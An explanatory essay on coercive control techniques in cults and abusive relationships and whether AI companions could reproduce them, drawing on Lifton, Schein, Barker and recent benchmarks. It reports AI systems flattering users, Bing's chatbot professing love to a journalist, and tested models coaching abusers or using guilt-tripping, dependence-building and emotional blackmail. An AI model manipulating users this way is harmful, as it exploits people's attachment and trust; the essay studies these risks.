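# Coercive control techniques in high-demand groups, and whether an AI companion could reproduce them

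## What thought reform, coercive control and AI companions are

Coercive control techniques are ways of gaining lasting power over a person by changing their surroundings and relationships, with or without physical force. Writers on prison camps, cults and abusive partners describe much the same five techniques: isolation, love bombing, incremental commitment, control of information and manufactured dependence. In the classic cases, people use these techniques on other people. But the techniques work largely through conversation, and millions of people now have long private conversations with chatbots, some of which companies sell as friends or romantic partners. Whether software could use the same techniques is therefore a practical question.

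### How the idea arose

The word "brainwashing" entered English in 1950. *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator* recounts that the American journalist Edward Hunter presented it as a translation of a Chinese phrase and used it for the forcible indoctrination of adults and children in Maoist ideology. The sociologist Massimo Introvigne writes in *Brainwashing* that Hunter was also a CIA agent. The Korean War then made the word famous. In 1952 Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured US airmen publicly confessed to germ warfare against North Korea, and after the armistice of 1953 one British and 21 American prisoners refused to go home and moved to communist China. *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of Cold War neuroscience, says the press attributed such cases to sophisticated mental coercion based on Pavlov's work on conditioning.

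Researchers who interviewed the prisoners gave a less alarming account. Starting in 1953, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed returned American servicemen, as well as Western civilians and Chinese refugees who had gone through indoctrination in China. He called the process "thought reform" and later described it under eight criteria; the psychologist Edgar Schein called it "coercive persuasion". Lifton also found that the servicemen's thinking soon returned to normal at home, and in 1956 the US Army reported that it had found no conclusively documented case of a brainwashed American prisoner in Korea. So even the original cases are much better evidence that captors could extract confessions and cooperation than that they could instill lasting beliefs.

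In the 1970s the idea moved from politics to religion. New religious movements were multiplying in the United States, and the psychologist Margaret Singer, who had studied Korean War prisoners, argued that cults used brainwashing and other religions did not. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* describes her theory as the central doctrine of the American anti-cult movement. Activists went on to practise "deprogramming", an attempt to reverse the supposed brainwashing. Introvigne, who rejects the theory along with most scholars of new religions, objects that it is circular, because its proponents call a group a cult if it brainwashes, and infer the brainwashing from beliefs they think nobody in their right mind would hold. That objection seems right about the word "brainwashing", but it has less force against a list of techniques, because an outsider can check whether a group stops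 its members from seeing their parents without judging what the members believe.

Research on abusive partners produced a similar list. From the 1970s, women who went to refuges after leaving violent men described abuse that went beyond beatings. The men had also cut them off from friends, controlled the money, set rules for housework and dress, and checked that the women followed them. In the 1980s an intervention project in Duluth, Minnesota, arranged such accounts in a diagram, the Power and Control Wheel, whose segments include isolation, emotional abuse, economic abuse and threats. The sociologist Evan Stark later popularised the name "coercive control" for the whole pattern, and England and Wales made it a criminal offence in 2015. Some writers on domestic abuse compared battered women with prisoners of war, so the two lines of research were not fully independent. But their evidence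 came from different people in very different settings, which makes the overlap between the lists more interesting.

### Groups, couples, belief and obedience

A high-demand group asks its members for extensive commitment and regulates much of their lives. The term is less loaded than "cult" and leaves open whether the demands are harmful, so it can describe a strict monastery as well as a commune run by a swindler.

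Thought reform is a systematic attempt to change a person's beliefs and identity by controlling their surroundings. Coercive control is a continuing pattern of domination, usually by a partner, that takes away a person's freedom through isolation, rules, surveillance and threats. The methods overlap a good deal, but an institution or group typically carries out thought reform, and its aim is to change what a person believes. It has succeeded when a prisoner, for example, sincerely condemns himself. Coercive control can happen between just two people, and the controlling person wants obedience, whether or not the other person's beliefs change. A woman may despise her husband and understand exactly what he is doing, but still hand over her wages because she knows what will happen if she does not.

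Two further terms help in judging how strong a hold on someone is. Exit cost is what a person expects to lose or suffer by leaving, such as a home, a marriage, contact with children or physical safety. Retention rate is the share of people who join or start something and are still there after a stated time. A high retention rate can mean that people are happy to stay or that they would lose too much by leaving.

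### The five techniques

Isolation means weakening a person's contact with people outside the group or relationship. This can happen without a ban. For example, if a boyfriend sulks for a day every time his girlfriend visits her sister, she may stop visiting after some months.

Love bombing is showing someone intense affection and attention early in a relationship, which creates attachment and obligation. For example, at a group's weekend retreat, members she has just met might remember a newcomer's name, praise what she says and make sure she never eats alone. By Sunday evening, she would feel rude turning down the next invitation.

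Incremental commitment is a series of requests that start small and grow, with each making the next easier to accept. Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues (2026), in *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, describe a typical path into an abusive group that goes from an introductory meeting to a more intensive seminar and then a residential stay. At each step, refusing seems psychologically harder in the moment than giving way a little more, so the person keeps postponing the refusal.

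Control of information means shaping what a person hears, how they interpret it and whom they believe. A leader can do this without confiscating newspapers, for example by teaching followers that everyone who leaves becomes a bitter liar. A follower who later meets a former member then already has a reason to discount what that person says.

Manufactured dependence occurs when a group, partner or product creates or deepens a person's reliance on it. For example, a husband might persuade his wife to give up her job and then pay her an allowance, so that she needs him for money she used to earn. This differs from the many harmless ways people depend on each other because he created the need.

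Researchers classify these techniques in different ways. Tinelli and colleagues use the concept of group psychological abuse, which they define as a systematic process in which leaders and members repeatedly use abusive strategies to dominate individuals, restructure their identity and keep them dependent. They take six strategies from earlier literature: isolation, control of information, control over personal life, emotional abuse, indoctrination into an absolute belief system, and the imposition of a unique authority. Only isolation and control of information appear on both lists. In their definition, the strategies maintain dependence, and they include warmth and small steps in their account of how people join.

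The same team surveyed 232 people with psychology degrees in Italy between November 2024 and April 2025, to find out how the profession pictures such groups. One open question invited respondents to list the strategies that abusive groups use, and 193 gave usable answers:

| Strategy named | Share of 193 answers |
|---|---|
| Manipulation or persuasion in general | 50% |
| Isolation | 39% |
| Indoctrination, brainwashing, coercion or control of thoughts and behaviour | 30% |
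| Love bombing | 24% |
| Threats, guilt, blackmail or fear | 20% |
| Gradual recruitment | 9% |

Respondents answered in their own words, so the 9% shows only that few of them mentioned gradual recruitment. The other 91% may still think it happens. The sample was small and self-selected. Half the respondents said they knew little or nothing about the subject, and they had drawn more on the internet, newspapers and television than on scientific literature, although 43% had met at least one relevant case in their work. The table is best read as a record of what clinicians associate with abusive groups. It cannot show how often such groups use each technique.

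In the same survey, 65% of respondents described members as fragile, vulnerable, weak or victims. Tinelli and colleagues hold that the evidence does not support the view that recruits were already ill, and they put more weight on circumstances such as a bereavement or a personal crisis. Respondents also rated 23 behaviours for harmfulness. "Promoting positive feelings among members" scored lowest, at 3.29, while every other item scored above 4. That seems sensible, since kindness is not harmful in itself. But an observer who sees only the affectionate first weeks has little to go on in telling love bombing from an ordinary welcome, and the same difficulty arises with a chatbot designed to be friendly.

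### How a chatbot keeps up a relationship

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot built to answer questions and do tasks, but some people use assistants as companions too. Most personal use seems to happen on assistants. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) surveyed Americans who turn to AI for social, emotional or similar purposes and found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while 8% had used Character.AI.

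Both products use a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to another and has no fixed character, so companies build systems around it to provide continuity.

An AI companion's persona comes from written instructions that the model receives before each reply. These can set a name, a life story, a tone and a way of treating the user, and either the company or the user may write them. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 28% of respondents had instructed their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. This differs from cults and marriages, where the person under influence usually cannot choose the other party's character.

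The persona lasts between conversations because the software has a memory. It stores earlier conversations, or notes on them, and inserts the relevant parts into the text that the model reads before it answers. If a user mentions a job interview on Monday, the companion can ask about it on Thursday. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older scripted companions, which were narrow and repetitive and whose limits were easy to notice.

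Some companion apps also send the first message. A timer or some other event prompts the model to write a greeting or a follow-up, which arrives on the user's phone as a notification, much like a text from a friend. The chatbot can reply at any hour, for as long as the user wants to continue. Nguyen and colleagues link this constant availability, together with personalisation, to repeated use and, for some people, to a habit of going to the AI first for emotional support.

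Chatbots are also trained on approval. Once a model can produce fluent text, developers typically show people alternative answers and record which they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on the prediction. This makes chatbots more helpful and more polite. But people often like an answer because it agrees with them, and the scoring can't reliably distinguish agreement from quality. The method is therefore known to produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which showed high rates of sycophancy and which OpenAI called "overly flattering or agreeable". In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 35% of companion users said that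 their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

The company that runs an AI companion is a third party in the user's relationship with it. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. They found that changes by the company, such as retiring a model or adding safety restrictions, felt more disruptive to people than anything from friends or public opinion. People responded by rewriting their instructions or moving the companion to a different platform. The samples are small and come from committed communities, so they show what such relationships can be like, not what is typical. They do make clear that users have only partial control over a companion's behaviour, because the company can change it overnight.

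### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship vary widely with the wording of the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots, while 10% of all adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Both uses were more common among younger adults. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives 20% and 7% for people aged 18 to 29, against 2% and 1% for those aged 65 and over. For American teenagers, Nguyen and colleagues cite 12% for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

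Other surveys report much higher figures. The Imagining the Digital Future Center counted 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users" in May 2026, but one of the seven qualifying uses was amusement or entertainment. Only 31% of these companion users, or about 8% of adult internet users, regarded their chatbot as a friend. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults in the same month, found that 35% had tried a companion app, including 10% who had done so only once and 8% who called themselves frequent users. In Britain, Enock and Margetts report in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 31% of regular language model users used them for personal and emotional support.

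The narrower measures are more relevant to the kind of long relationship in which the five techniques could matter. In the United States, they range from about 4% to 8% of adults, which is more than ten million people.

### Behaviour, effect and intention

Heavy or affectionate use is not in itself a problem. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish emotional reliance, the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support and regulation, from emotional overreliance, which is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's own judgement. Of 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance and 10.5% showed observable harm to the user or their relationships. Treating the first figure as the rate of harm would overstate the observable harm sixfold.

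For each technique, the claim that an AI "uses" it raises separate questions. One is whether the AI behaves this way at all, for example by discouraging a user from phoning a friend. Transcripts and tests can settle that. Another is whether the behaviour changes people, so that the user phones less often. To learn that, researchers have to compare people who encountered the behaviour with similar people who did not, since lonely people may seek out chatbots and also phone their friends less.

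Cases also differ in whether anyone intended the behaviour. A company might design a chatbot to hold on to its users, or a fraudster might write a persona for that purpose. The behaviour could also arise without a plan, if training on approval rewarded clingy replies because users liked them. Researchers who study human groups rarely have to consider this last case. Tinelli and colleagues describe the strategies of abusive groups as "intentional, planned, and pervasive", which would exclude a chatbot that picked up the same conduct through training, even if its effect on the user were identical.

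## The view that the techniques work on ordinary people and that an AI can use them

On one view, the five techniques work because of the situation they create, so they can change people who have no unusual weakness. Supporters of this view cite the range of people who went through thought reform in China. Lifton's article *Thought Reform of Chinese Intellectuals* (1956) mentions professors, students and peasants, Westerners as well as Chinese, and describes a programme of great emotional force. Some of the Westerners were missionaries and businessmen who had been hostile to communism. If a change of surroundings could shift the beliefs of people like these, it could presumably shift those of many others. And if the surroundings cause the change, it may not matter much who arranges them, so software that someone talks to for hours every day might be able to arrange enough of them to have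 a similar effect.

### Lifton's interviews in Hong Kong

*Thought reform and the psychology of totalism* (Lifton, 1961) draws on interviews with 25 Westerners who had been in prison and 15 Chinese citizens who had attended "revolutionary universities", colleges for political re-education. According to a review by Barnabas Ministry, Lifton conducted the interviews in 1954 and 1955, shortly after the subjects' release, and interviewed or surveyed many of them again in 1958.

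In a memoir excerpt on the website of the radio station KALW (2011), Lifton recalls that the reformers combined coercion and sometimes violence with powerful appeals to a new dawn for China. The combination matters to the theory because a prisoner who is only threatened learns to say what the guards want to hear. If he also responds to the appeals, he can see giving in as becoming a better person and go on believing that when the guards aren't there.

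Even so, the results were mixed. Lifton sorted the Western prisoners into the obviously confused, apparent converts and apparent resisters. He called them "apparent" because a person's stance on release could mislead. A man who denounced his captors might still have absorbed some of their reasoning, and one who praised them might stop after a few months among old friends.

The interviews are good evidence of what the process was like for the people in it. They can't show how often it worked, because everyone Lifton met had left mainland China, and a student who sincerely believed had little reason to go to Hong Kong. Lifton also had no comparison group of prisoners confined in the same way but without the political lessons. Schein's book *Coercive Persuasion* acknowledges that the Chinese influenced the ideology of only a small proportion of their many captives, and draws further evidence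 from the Western civilians who began reaching Hong Kong in 1953.

### The eight criteria as one mechanism

Lifton condensed what he had heard into eight criteria for judging whether a group practises thought reform. They make more sense as one mechanism, in which each part blocks a way out that the others leave open, than as a checklist. Suppose a woman in a commune watches its leader humiliate a child and thinks he was cruel.

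A member troubled by the leader's behaviour might normally ring her sister. Milieu control, the group's control of all communication, leaves her nobody outside to ask, and in time she stops raising such questions even with herself. Mystical manipulation makes her less likely to decide that the leader is an ordinary bully. Leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous, such as a prediction that comes true, and claim a higher purpose that justifies whatever they do. The group also discourages her from rejecting the teaching behind his behaviour by treating its doctrine as beyond question, which Lifton called sacred science.

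She is left to conclude that her own reaction must be wrong. The demand for purity divides the world into good and bad and turns her doubt into a moral failing, so she feels guilty. The cult of confession offers relief, because the others praise her honesty when she admits the doubt in front of them, but they also learn where she is weak. Loaded language supplies a stock word for what she felt, perhaps "ego", which cuts the thought short. Under doctrine over person, Lifton's seventh criterion, she then revises her memory until the scene becomes a lesson that the child needed. If she still thinks of leaving, she faces the dispensing of existence, the group's view that outsiders are evil or non-people, which would apply to her if she left.

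*Thought-Reform System* (2024), a summary adapted from a book by the sociologist Janja Lalich and Madeleine Tobias, makes stronger claims, including that under loaded language "the mind atrophies from disuse". Forty interviews can't establish such claims. The criteria are more useful for describing a person's surroundings.

*How Cults Manipulate a Person's Thinking and Behavior*, another text on Lalich's website, explains why the mechanism should work on ordinary people. Each practice rests on an absolute belief, which leaves the person torn and forces a choice, and most people choose "all" when their surroundings offer only all-or-nothing answers. The text says Lifton thought that everyone has some potential for such a commitment. But it also says that totalism, his name for a world of extremes, arises when immoderate character traits meet an immoderate ideology, so personality still makes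 a difference. People who hold this view claim that those at risk far outnumber the gullible or the ill, but not that the techniques would work on anybody.

### How the change happens

Schein divided the process into three stages, a scheme he borrowed from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin. In the first, unfreezing, captors take away whatever supports a prisoner's view of himself. He gets no letters, hears accusations all day and nobody treats him as the doctor or priest he was, until changing would be a relief. In the second, changing, he adopts a new view of himself, often by identifying with someone further along, such as a cellmate who has already confessed. In the third, refreezing, the people around him confirm the new view and it becomes part of his ordinary life.

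The last stage implies that a person's new beliefs should fade if he goes home to old friends, because he loses the people who confirmed them. This fits the American servicemen whose thinking soon returned to normal after their release. It also suggests that a group outside prison would do best to keep its members close after they have adopted its beliefs.

Singer adapted the theory to groups that people join freely, and listed six conditions. The group keeps a member unaware that it has a plan to change her. It controls her time and surroundings, and it makes her feel powerless. It uses rewards and punishments to discourage her old habits, and also to teach her new beliefs and behaviour. It has a closed system of logic, in which any criticism counts as a sign of a fault in the critic. Hiding the plan partly serves the purpose that locked doors served in the Chinese prisons, because a woman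 who signs up for a weekend course can turn down the next one but can't refuse a whole programme she doesn't know about.

The social psychologist Alexandra Stein, a former member of a political cult, explains the bond between follower and leader through attachment theory, the study of how children rely on the adults who look after them. A frightened child runs to a parent, but if the parent is also what frightens the child, the child cannot settle on either approach or flight. Stein argues that a controlling leader puts adults in the same position. He separates them from other people who could comfort them, then frightens them, then offers himself as the refuge. Because he is the source of both fear and comfort, more fear can make a follower cling to him more. She cannot resolve this contradiction, so she stops thinking clearly about the relationship, though she may still do her job well.

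Stein's account explains why cruelty can strengthen loyalty, which the other accounts leave unclear. It also applies to relationships between only two people, so it covers abusive marriages as well as communes. Its weakness is that it relies heavily on former members' recollections. They can report that they felt both terror and devotion, but it is harder for them to know which of the two kept them in the group.

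### Hassan's BITE model and its test

The counsellor Steven Hassan turned this tradition into a practical checklist. In *Robert Jay Lifton's Eight Criteria of Thought Reform (Brainwashing, Mind Control)*, he writes that Lifton's book was instrumental in his deprogramming from Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church in 1976. His BITE model sorts controlling practices into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. For example, rules about sleep and money fall under behaviour, and a ban on critical questions falls under thought.

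Hassan tested the model by asking former members how far their groups had engaged in each of the four kinds of practice. He found little sign that the four were separate, since people who reported strict rules about daily life also tended to report censorship, forbidden questions and guilt. Factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying scores that could account for a set of answers, reduced the four parts to nearly one.

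Lifton's supporters can take this as support for his view, since they would expect the parts of one mechanism to occur together. But a person who is angry with a group may also rate it badly on everything. Either way, because the four kinds of control nearly always occur together in the data, we can't tell from the data what one of them would do alone. This matters for AI because a chatbot might put emotional pressure on its user without controlling when she sleeps or whom she lives with.

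Former members are valuable witnesses because they know about practices that a group hides from visitors. But a sample of former members excludes contented current members, and probably includes few recruits who left early without much distress. Some respondents will also have learned the vocabulary of mind control after they left, from books such as Hassan's own. The respondents' answers therefore can't show how common such control is, or that it kept them in the group.

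### From human controllers to an AI companion

Some of these accounts do not require a group. Stein's requires a single figure who both frightens and comforts, and one controller could meet most of Singer's conditions alone. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) discusses 18 traits, several of which would remove limits that have always held back human controllers, though the paper is about harm in general and does not offer a theory of thought reform.

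These techniques take effort, which limits how many people a group or a partner can control. A group's members have to give up many evenings to win over a newcomer, and a jealous husband can watch only one wife. An AI companion is always available and can carry on a very large number of relationships at once. Pretending also puts no strain on it. Knox and colleagues point out that people find it draining to display feelings they do not have, so what they show and what they feel usually move closer together. This need not happen in software, which could express perfect warmth for years while serving a purpose that harms the user.

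An AI companion could also remember almost everything a user tells it, whereas a human confidant forgets most of what he hears. In the mechanism Lifton describes, the group needs guilt and public ritual to extract confessions, but people often volunteer them to AI companions, and the system may still have them a year later. Knox and colleagues expect that this intimate knowledge, together with the user's attachment, could make companions even more persuasive than ordinary chatbots, which had already rivalled people at persuasion in several experiments.

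Friendships and love affairs end because somebody dies, moves away or loses patience, but a relationship with an AI companion has no such natural end, and the company that sells the companion has a commercial reason to keep the relationship going. Schein's last stage, in which other people confirm the new outlook, would be easy to sustain if the confirmation came from a companion that the user carried everywhere on a phone.

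The biggest difference may be the scale of central control. A company can change the instructions for all of its AI companions at once, while a cult leader depends on lieutenants, who can misunderstand him or refuse. Knox and colleagues worry that as AI makes up a larger share of people's relationships, fewer humans will be able to influence them, and whoever controls the AI could steer many people in the same direction.

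A chatbot can use these techniques without anyone intending harm. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and that it was in love with him. Microsoft had nothing obvious to gain from this. Knox and colleagues suggest several ways in which possessive behaviour might arise, including training that rewards long conversations and the many jealous lovers in the fiction and online posts that models learn from. Users may also choose a possessive companion. Character.AI, for example, has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend".

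This is a fairly convincing argument about what is possible, but much weaker evidence that anything of the sort is happening on a large scale. Knox and colleagues included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful, and they drew on science fiction as well as real incidents and expert discussion. They present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

Some of the traits that Knox and colleagues describe also make companions less like the leaders in Stein's account. Users can switch many companions off, rewind them or rewrite their memories, which no prisoner could do to an interrogator. Many companions are also unconditionally friendly, whereas Stein's followers are afraid of their leader. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who was instead afraid for his companion, and worried about what would become of her if he could no longer talk to her. This kind of guilt might still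 keep someone attached, but it would work differently from terror.

### What models produce when researchers set them up to manipulate

Three recent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases for comparing models, tested whether language models can produce tactics like these. In each, the researchers either asked for manipulation or gave the model a goal that encouraged it, and none tried the tactics on real people. Such tests can show that a model is able to produce a tactic, but not that it is inclined to use the tactic unasked or that the tactic would change a real person's behaviour.

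*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) is the benchmark closest to research on abusive partners. It tests whether a model will coach one person in manipulating another. Its labels for judging answers draw partly on Evan Stark's work on coercive control and include isolation, emotional manipulation and demands for exclusivity. The researchers wrote 110 prompts, half as if from would-be manipulators and half as if from people who suspected that someone was manipulating them, and gave them to an agent running on a small local model, Llama 3.2. A second model labeled 69% of the answers to manipulators as harmful help, compared with less than 2% of the answers to possible victims. Adding a general safety instruction reduced the first figure only to 60%.

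The exact rate is uncertain. Three human annotators agreed well on whether the model had refused, but much less on whether it had given harmful help (a reliability of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). Tan and colleagues also report 36.4% for manipulators' prompts under another judge, but that figure probably covers the whole set of 110 prompts, because the same row gives 48.2% for protective advice, which is possible with 110 prompts but not with 55. If so, it almost matches the first judge's overall rate of 35.5%. In 20 longer scenarios with a manipulator, where the prompt included earlier conversation, the first judge found harmful help in 30%. The results don't show how larger commercial models would respond, but they suggest that a controlling partner could get usable advice from a free program on his own computer.

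*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as persuaders. Eight models, all released by 2024, received 472 unethical tasks, such as selling a dubious financial plan, and further tests used 100 ethically neutral tasks. GPT-4o played the target in conversations of up to 15 turns. Another model then rated how clearly each of 15 unethical strategies appeared, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). One strategy, "Exploitative Cult Tactics", covers love bombing followed by isolation, manipulation of information and sleep deprivation. Social isolation and creating dependency are separate strategies.

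Deception and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common techniques, and the cult category was one of the two least used. That isn't very reassuring, because cult tactics take weeks and the persuaders had only 15 turns of one or two sentences each.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used unethical strategies heavily in those it accepted. In the neutral tasks, its scores rose when it knew the target's weaknesses, from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping. Liu and colleagues conclude that models exploit vulnerabilities they can see. But their published prompt lists the unethical strategies and tells the persuader to choose among them with the target's weaknesses in mind, so much of the increase could come from following instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, so it scored its own conversations,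 although human checkers found 92.6% of its assessments accurate.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three benchmarks, covers situations closer to everyday chatbot use, such as emotional support, shopping and life planning. It tested 13 models on 1,000 four-turn scenarios. A judge model scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Four models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. A total of 30 could reflect faint traces of every strategy or moderate use of five or six. The most common strategies included flattery and excessive empathy. Encouraging dependence averaged between 2 and 3 points, and emotional blackmail less than 1. Both appeared mainly in the later turns, which is at least consistent with the idea that relational pressure takes time to build.

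The set-up raised these scores. Each model received a hidden goal, a description of the user's weaknesses and an instruction to plan how to reach the goal. The judge could read that private plan and had instructions not to give a zero lightly. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for differences in annotators' strictness, the judge's scores correlated only moderately with the human scores (0.459). The benchmark is therefore better for ranking models than for measuring how manipulative any of them is.

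Yue and colleagues also report that the simulated users' resistance fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. This provides almost no evidence about people, because the same judge scored both quantities and the program playing the user was instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI hit one of its weak points.

In a follow-up experiment more relevant to companion apps, the researchers changed the models' instructions, a few lines that the user never sees. Some of the new instructions told the model to keep the conversation going, steer the user towards an option or make the user more dependent. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When the instructions told it to respect the user's autonomy, the two scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither change made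 much difference to the simulated user's resistance. GPT-5.4 was among the most capable models in the test but not among the most manipulative, so high manipulation scores are not simply a result of general ability.

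## The view that recruits mostly choose to join and soon leave

If the five techniques work on ordinary people, a group that uses them intensively should keep most of the people exposed to them. In 1979 the British sociologist Eileen Barker began to check this by following more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon. Barker reports in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011) that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left within two years. Many sociologists of religion conclude from results like these that recruits choose to join, for their own reasons, and that most later change their minds.

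### Barker's count in London

Few groups had a worse reputation for mind control than the Unification Church. Its members, known in the press as Moonies, gave up careers to sell flowers in the street, and many married a near stranger Moon had picked for them. Barker spent about two years negotiating access on her own terms, which included independent funding and a list of all the British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

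The workshops used at least two of the five techniques. One was incremental commitment. Newcomers came for a weekend, and recruiters then invited them to stay for seven days and later for 21. Recruiters also did a good deal of love bombing. The Spectator's review of the book (1984) described how they never left a guest alone and gave each one a lot of flattering attention. In San Francisco, Barker herself received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

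The psychiatrist Marc Galanter did a similar study of 104 people in the United States. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he reports that 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, combine the two studies up to the point of joining and give Barker's figures alone for the two years after that. The head counts below are approximate because they are computed from their percentages.

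| Stage | Share of all who started | Share of the previous stage | Barker's 1,017 people | Galanter's 104 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day workshop | 100% | | 1,017 | 104 |
| Seven-day workshop | 29–30% | about 30% | about 300 | 30 |
| 21-day workshop | 17–18% | about 60% | about 180 | 18 |
| Joined full time | 8–9% | about 50% | 80–90 | 9 |
| Still full time after one year | 5% | about 60% | about 50 | not followed |
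| Still full time after two years | 4% | about 80% | about 40 | not followed |

Seven in ten people went home straight after the first weekend, by far the biggest loss. Of those still in the church after a year, roughly four in five were there a year later, although the numbers are small and the percentages rounded. The counts fit two explanations for the slower losses. The least interested people may have already gone, or each step may have made the next one easier to take and harder to refuse.

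A retention rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured from the first weekend or from joining. Of everyone who came for a weekend, 4% were full-time members two years later, compared with nearly half of those who joined. Even 4% is not obviously low for a weekend's recruitment, given what membership demanded.

The numbers are much smaller when counted from the first contact in the street. Anthony and Robbins cite Barker's estimate that about one in 100 people whom recruiters approached agreed to attend. Combined with the 4%, that means about one in 2,500 of those approached were still in the church after two years. Published upper limits for people who visited a centre vary tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%, so the workshop figures are more reliable.

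### Who joined

Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects could be reversed, and she did not base this only on the low numbers. If the workshops alone had produced converts, different kinds of people should have reacted to them in much the same way, and they did not. According to Anthony and Robbins, the people who joined tended to come from conventional, respectable homes, had more childhood contact with organised religion than a matched comparison group, and were more likely to say that they had been trying to improve the world. Isolated, drifting and unhappy young adults, who might seem the easiest to influence, mostly did not join or soon left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that many converts were attracted by the religious teaching itself, which outsiders tended to ignore.

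Galanter's results complicate this view. The people who joined in his study believed in the church's teaching no more than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. So at the last step, joining may have depended on the strength of those outside ties. This result is only suggestive, because the study had just nine joiners and about 21 late dropouts. It also doesn't show that the church isolated anyone, since the joiners may already have had fewer friends when they arrived.

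Galanter also studied established converts. Anthony and Robbins report that 39% of them said they had had serious emotional problems before joining, and that 90% had already been involved in another new religion. The converts' distress fell after they joined, and fell most in those who felt closest to the group. This supports the idea that members got something they valued. But if the relief depended on that closeness, leaving would have put it at risk, and Galanter did find that thinking about leaving was stressful.

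Other studies suggest that contact with a cult puts many people off. Anthony and Robbins describe a 1980 survey of 1,000 high-school students in the San Francisco area, more than half of whom had already met a cult or one of its recruiters. Of these, 70% had never thought about joining and 3% said they were members. Students who had met a recruiter were less willing to attend a cult event than those who had not, by 45% to 60%. In Toronto, the psychiatrist Saul Levine studied several hundred young people who had left home for tight-knit religious or political groups, and found that more than 90% returned within two years. He asked, "If recruitment techniques are so sinister, why do they so rarely work?" and estimated that one person joined for every 500 approached.

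### Why most sociologists rejected the word

Dick Anthony, Thomas Robbins and the sociologist James Richardson developed much of the scholarly case against brainwashing as an explanation for religious conversion. One of their arguments is that thought reform had weak results in Chinese prisons, where guards controlled every hour of a prisoner's day, so recruiters who could not confine people should have achieved even less. Anthony and Robbins add that the few Western prisoners in Lifton's study whose convictions did change already had a habit of all-or-nothing commitment.

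Singer answered that affection can work better than force. Richardson criticised her for applying findings from prisons so readily to groups that people could leave, and he was right that the prison studies don't support her claim. They don't refute it either, because the guards made little effort to befriend prisoners, and people might not resist a kind host the way they resist a captor.

Much of the evidence for brainwashing came from former members. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, points out that supporters of the theory rarely studied current members and relied especially on people who had been deprogrammed. Many studies found that members who left on their own were much less hostile to their old groups than deprogrammed members were, which suggests that deprogramming caused some of the hostility. But people who could leave unaided may already have been less tightly bound to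 the group, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Current members aren't neutral either, since Barker found that they stressed the good points of their movement and kept quiet about the bad ones.

Like Introvigne, the critics also object to the word itself. Anthony and Robbins see the whole conflict as religious, with people who distrust mystical experience and intense emotion redescribing them as trance or regression. Public opinion at the time gives their view some support. In January 1979, two months after more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, Albert Gollin asked residents of Washington, DC, what they thought of several religious movements, including one he had made up. Barker reports that one in ten claimed to have heard of the invented movement and more than a quarter disapproved of it. Nearly a third were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their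 families.

Some parents acted on such views by paying deprogrammers as much as tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up their faith. Barker notes that most of these children would probably have left anyway, and that many went back to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. If the sociologists are right that most recruits leave voluntarily, deprogramming often did more harm than waiting would have.

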